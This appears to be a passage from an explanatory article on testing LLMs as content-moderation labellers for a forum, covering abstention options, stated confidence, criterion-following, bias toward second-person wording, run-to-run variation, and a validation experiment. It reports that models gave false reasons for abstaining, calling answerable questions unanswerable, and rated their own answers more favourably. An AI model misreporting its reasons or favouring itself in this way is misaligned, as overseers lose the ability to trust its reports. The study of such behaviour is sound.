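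On other tasks, models often choose the unsure option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 logic questions whose correct answer was always "true" or "false". When "Unknown" was added as a third answer, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding it to questions that already had four options made little difference.

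The third answer had about the same effect whether it was called "Unknown", "Indeterminate", "I don't know", or even an irrelevant word ("Triangular" or "Cerulean"). One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues argue that the extra option can trigger abstention whether or not the model is uncertain. Their evidence is that, with the option removed, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models' overall accuracy without the option was about 79%, which implies that they were right on roughly 86% of the questions they hadn't abstained on. So they had abstained more on questions they were likely to get wrong. If the forum wants a label only when it is at least 80% likely to be correct, abstaining on questions the models get right 66% of the time is the correct decision.

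The reasons models give for abstaining are less useful. When Ling and colleagues asked models whether the problem was their ability or an unanswerable question, the models answered that the question was unanswerable at least 94.6% of the time, although every question had an answer. If a model presses the forum's "I can't decide" button and selects "The comment could reasonably mean two different things", the moderators shouldn't take this as evidence that the comment is ambiguous.

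### Asking models how confident they are

The moderators could ask the model for probabilities instead. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B judge whether a comment was hate speech by dividing 100% between "yes", "no" and "unclear". For all three models, these probabilities were closer than the model's single most likely label to the shares of people who chose each answer. This improvement is easy to achieve, because a single label puts all the weight on one answer and people are often divided.

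A second dataset, of news sentences, provides better evidence. Among the sentences that a model labelled factual, those with a higher probability tended to have more human votes for "factual". The same was true of sentences labelled opinion, but not of those labelled mixed. For hate speech, people agreed most about the comments that the models labelled with the most certainty, but the relationship was uneven at lower certainty.

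Wang and Li used the models' answers and 300 human-labelled comments to estimate how hate speech differed between platforms. Keeping the probabilities instead of just the top labels saved only 1% to 7% of the human labelling, depending on the model.

A model's stated confidence may mainly predict whether it will give the same label again. In the experiment with 3,000 tweets, Reiter and colleagues compared stated confidence with how often the model's label matched other labels. The average gap between confidence and match rate was 7 to 10 percentage points when the other label came from another run of the same model and task design. For offensive language, the gap was 16 points when the comparison was with the majority label of human annotators and 22 points when it was with an individual annotator's label.

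Asking for confidence also changed the labels, raising the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowering the share labelled hate speech by 1 point. When a request contained six tweets instead of one, average confidence about offensive language fell by 6.6 points for the same tweets. The moderators should therefore decide before testing a model whether to ask for confidence.

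Models make more mistakes on items that people find doubtful. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), five models had error rates of 4% to 10% on 79 items that people had labelled with confidence, and 24% to 48% on 21 items that people were unsure about. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) studied four small models on four content moderation datasets. The models were less certain when people disagreed more. However, when a model chose a label that no human annotator had chosen, the two larger models were more confident than the two smaller ones. Reviewing only low-confidence labels would miss some of these errors.

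### Whether models follow the rule

The choice of model and task design can change the labels a lot. Reiter and colleagues found that, across 84 combinations of the two, models labelled between 14.5% and 53.0% of the same tweets as hate speech. When they left out the designs that asked for confidence, the share labelled as hate speech still varied 1.9 times as much between task designs for models as between screen layouts for people. This comparison is approximate because the designs and layouts were not the same.

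Stating a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models three separate rules, one each for offensive wording, harmful intent, and practical instructions for causing harm. To create an answer key, another model, GPT-4.1, scored each text on six features without seeing the rules, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. The majority vote of five human annotators matched this key on 82% to 98% of a test sample, depending on the rule.

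Texts that broke one rule but not another were the most revealing. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" expresses harmful intent but contains no instructions, so it breaks only the intent rule, yet one model flagged it under both. When the two rules called for different labels, GPT-5.2 got both right for only 17% to 53% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 25% for random guessing. The same model was 76% to 91% accurate on the datasets' original labels, which combine several kinds of harm. Some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, but probably not most of them.

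So a model could flag any insulting language on the forum without applying the rule about demeaning people. The moderators can test this with comments that contain an insult but don't break the rule, such as those that quote an insult to condemn it.

People reported more violations when they answered factual questions than when they judged the rule, but it is unclear whether models do the same. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a test, because the answer key came from separate features and the models' verdicts came from the rules. Under the rule about offensive wording, all four models mostly erred in the opposite direction from people, flagging texts that were not violations according to the features. Under the other two rules, the direction varied with the model and dataset. However, a different model had scored the features, and the researchers chose the cut-offs.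 Lower cut-offs could have reversed the result. A proper test would ask the same model the factual questions and the rule question in separate requests.

Models can also react to features of a comment that the question doesn't mention. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments using the same question and definitions that human raters had received. The raters considered 7.6% of the comments toxic, while the model flagged 22%. Among comments that the raters considered harmless, the model flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar form, and 51% of those with at least four such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

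Changing the wording showed that it was part of the cause. The model labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "you" was replaced with "they". All seven models that Yue and Vance tested flagged harmless comments more often when the comments addressed someone directly. On the forum, this would make ordinary replies look more toxic than comments that start a discussion.

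### Disagreement between runs and between models

If ten people with the same instructions split six to four, they may have understood the rule differently, because each read it for themselves. Ten runs of one model are more like asking one person ten times. Suppose a model gives the answer "breaks the rule" a probability of 60% for a comment. At a temperature setting of 1, the model chooses answers in proportion to their probabilities, so it will flag the comment in about six runs out of ten. At a temperature of 0, it will choose the likelier answer in nearly every run, even though the rule is no clearer.

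Random variation between runs can be large. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models score each response ten times on a numerical scale at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent models gave their most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time, while others did so only 40% to 50% of the time. Too little variation can also be a problem, and it is harder to notice. If a model always reads the rule about quoted insults the same way, its labels will match across runs and won't reveal the gap in the rule.

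Using several models adds different readings of the instructions, but also differences unrelated to them. One model may be too weak to follow a long rule, and another may have learned in training to flag anything hostile. Models can also share a mistake, as they do with "you", so their agreement doesn't prove that the instructions are clear.

Disagreement between models is still useful for finding items that people should look at. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models label the same texts with identical instructions. Two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 8% of the time on texts where the three researchers agreed, and about 25% of the time on texts where the researchers disagreed.

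The researchers then clarified the instructions for one study and labelled its texts again. Krippendorff's alpha among them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with them more. Two small models agreed with them less, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow. The researchers had written the new rules and already knew the texts, so new annotators would probably gain less. The models had no memory of the first round, so their improvement is more convincing.

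The moderators could therefore have several capable models label a large batch of comments, then send people the comments the models disagreed on and a random sample of those on which all the models agreed.

### Checking a model annotator

Before relying on a model, the moderators can run a small experiment with the unsure option and a statement of purpose:

1. Collect about 300 new comments. Have several people label each one under the forum's full instructions, and have a moderator settle the cases that divide them.
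2. Write four versions of the model's instructions, with and without the purpose statement and with and without the unsure option. Where the purpose statement is missing, put in a neutral sentence of similar length.
3. Have the model label every comment under all four versions, with one comment per request and the same settings throughout.
4. Repeat each version at least once to see how many labels change by chance.
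5. Compare the labels with one another and with the human labels.

Suppose people decide that 80 of the 300 comments break the rule, and the model gives these results:

| Model's instructions | Flagged | Unsure | Violations passed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 90 | – | 10 | 20 |
| Purpose statement | 78 | – | 20 | 18 |
| Neutral sentence, unsure option | 74 | 30 | 7 | 13 |
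| Purpose statement, unsure option | 72 | 12 | 17 | 14 |

With two answer options, the purpose statement reduces the number of flags by 12. Suppose 18 comments changed from a flag to a pass and six changed the other way. If the statement had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. Judged against the human labels, the change is harmful, because the model misses twice as many violations and flags only two fewer harmless comments.

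The unsure option does better. With the neutral sentence, the model marks 30 comments as unsure, and the number of wrong labels falls from 30 to 20. When it had to choose, it labeled only 20 of those 30 comments correctly, or 67%, which is below the forum's threshold of 80%. Reviewing them at 40 cents each costs $12 and prevents ten errors that would cost about $2 each. But with the purpose statement, the model uses the option for only 12 comments, so testing the option without the statement would have given the wrong idea of how it works in the final instructions.

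The moderators should compare the model with people, not only with another model, because models share errors. Philipp and colleagues also found that four of five models rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than models from other families did. The moderators should record the exact model version and repeat the check when it changes, since Reiter and colleagues found that the same change in design could raise one model's rate of hate speech labels and lower another's.
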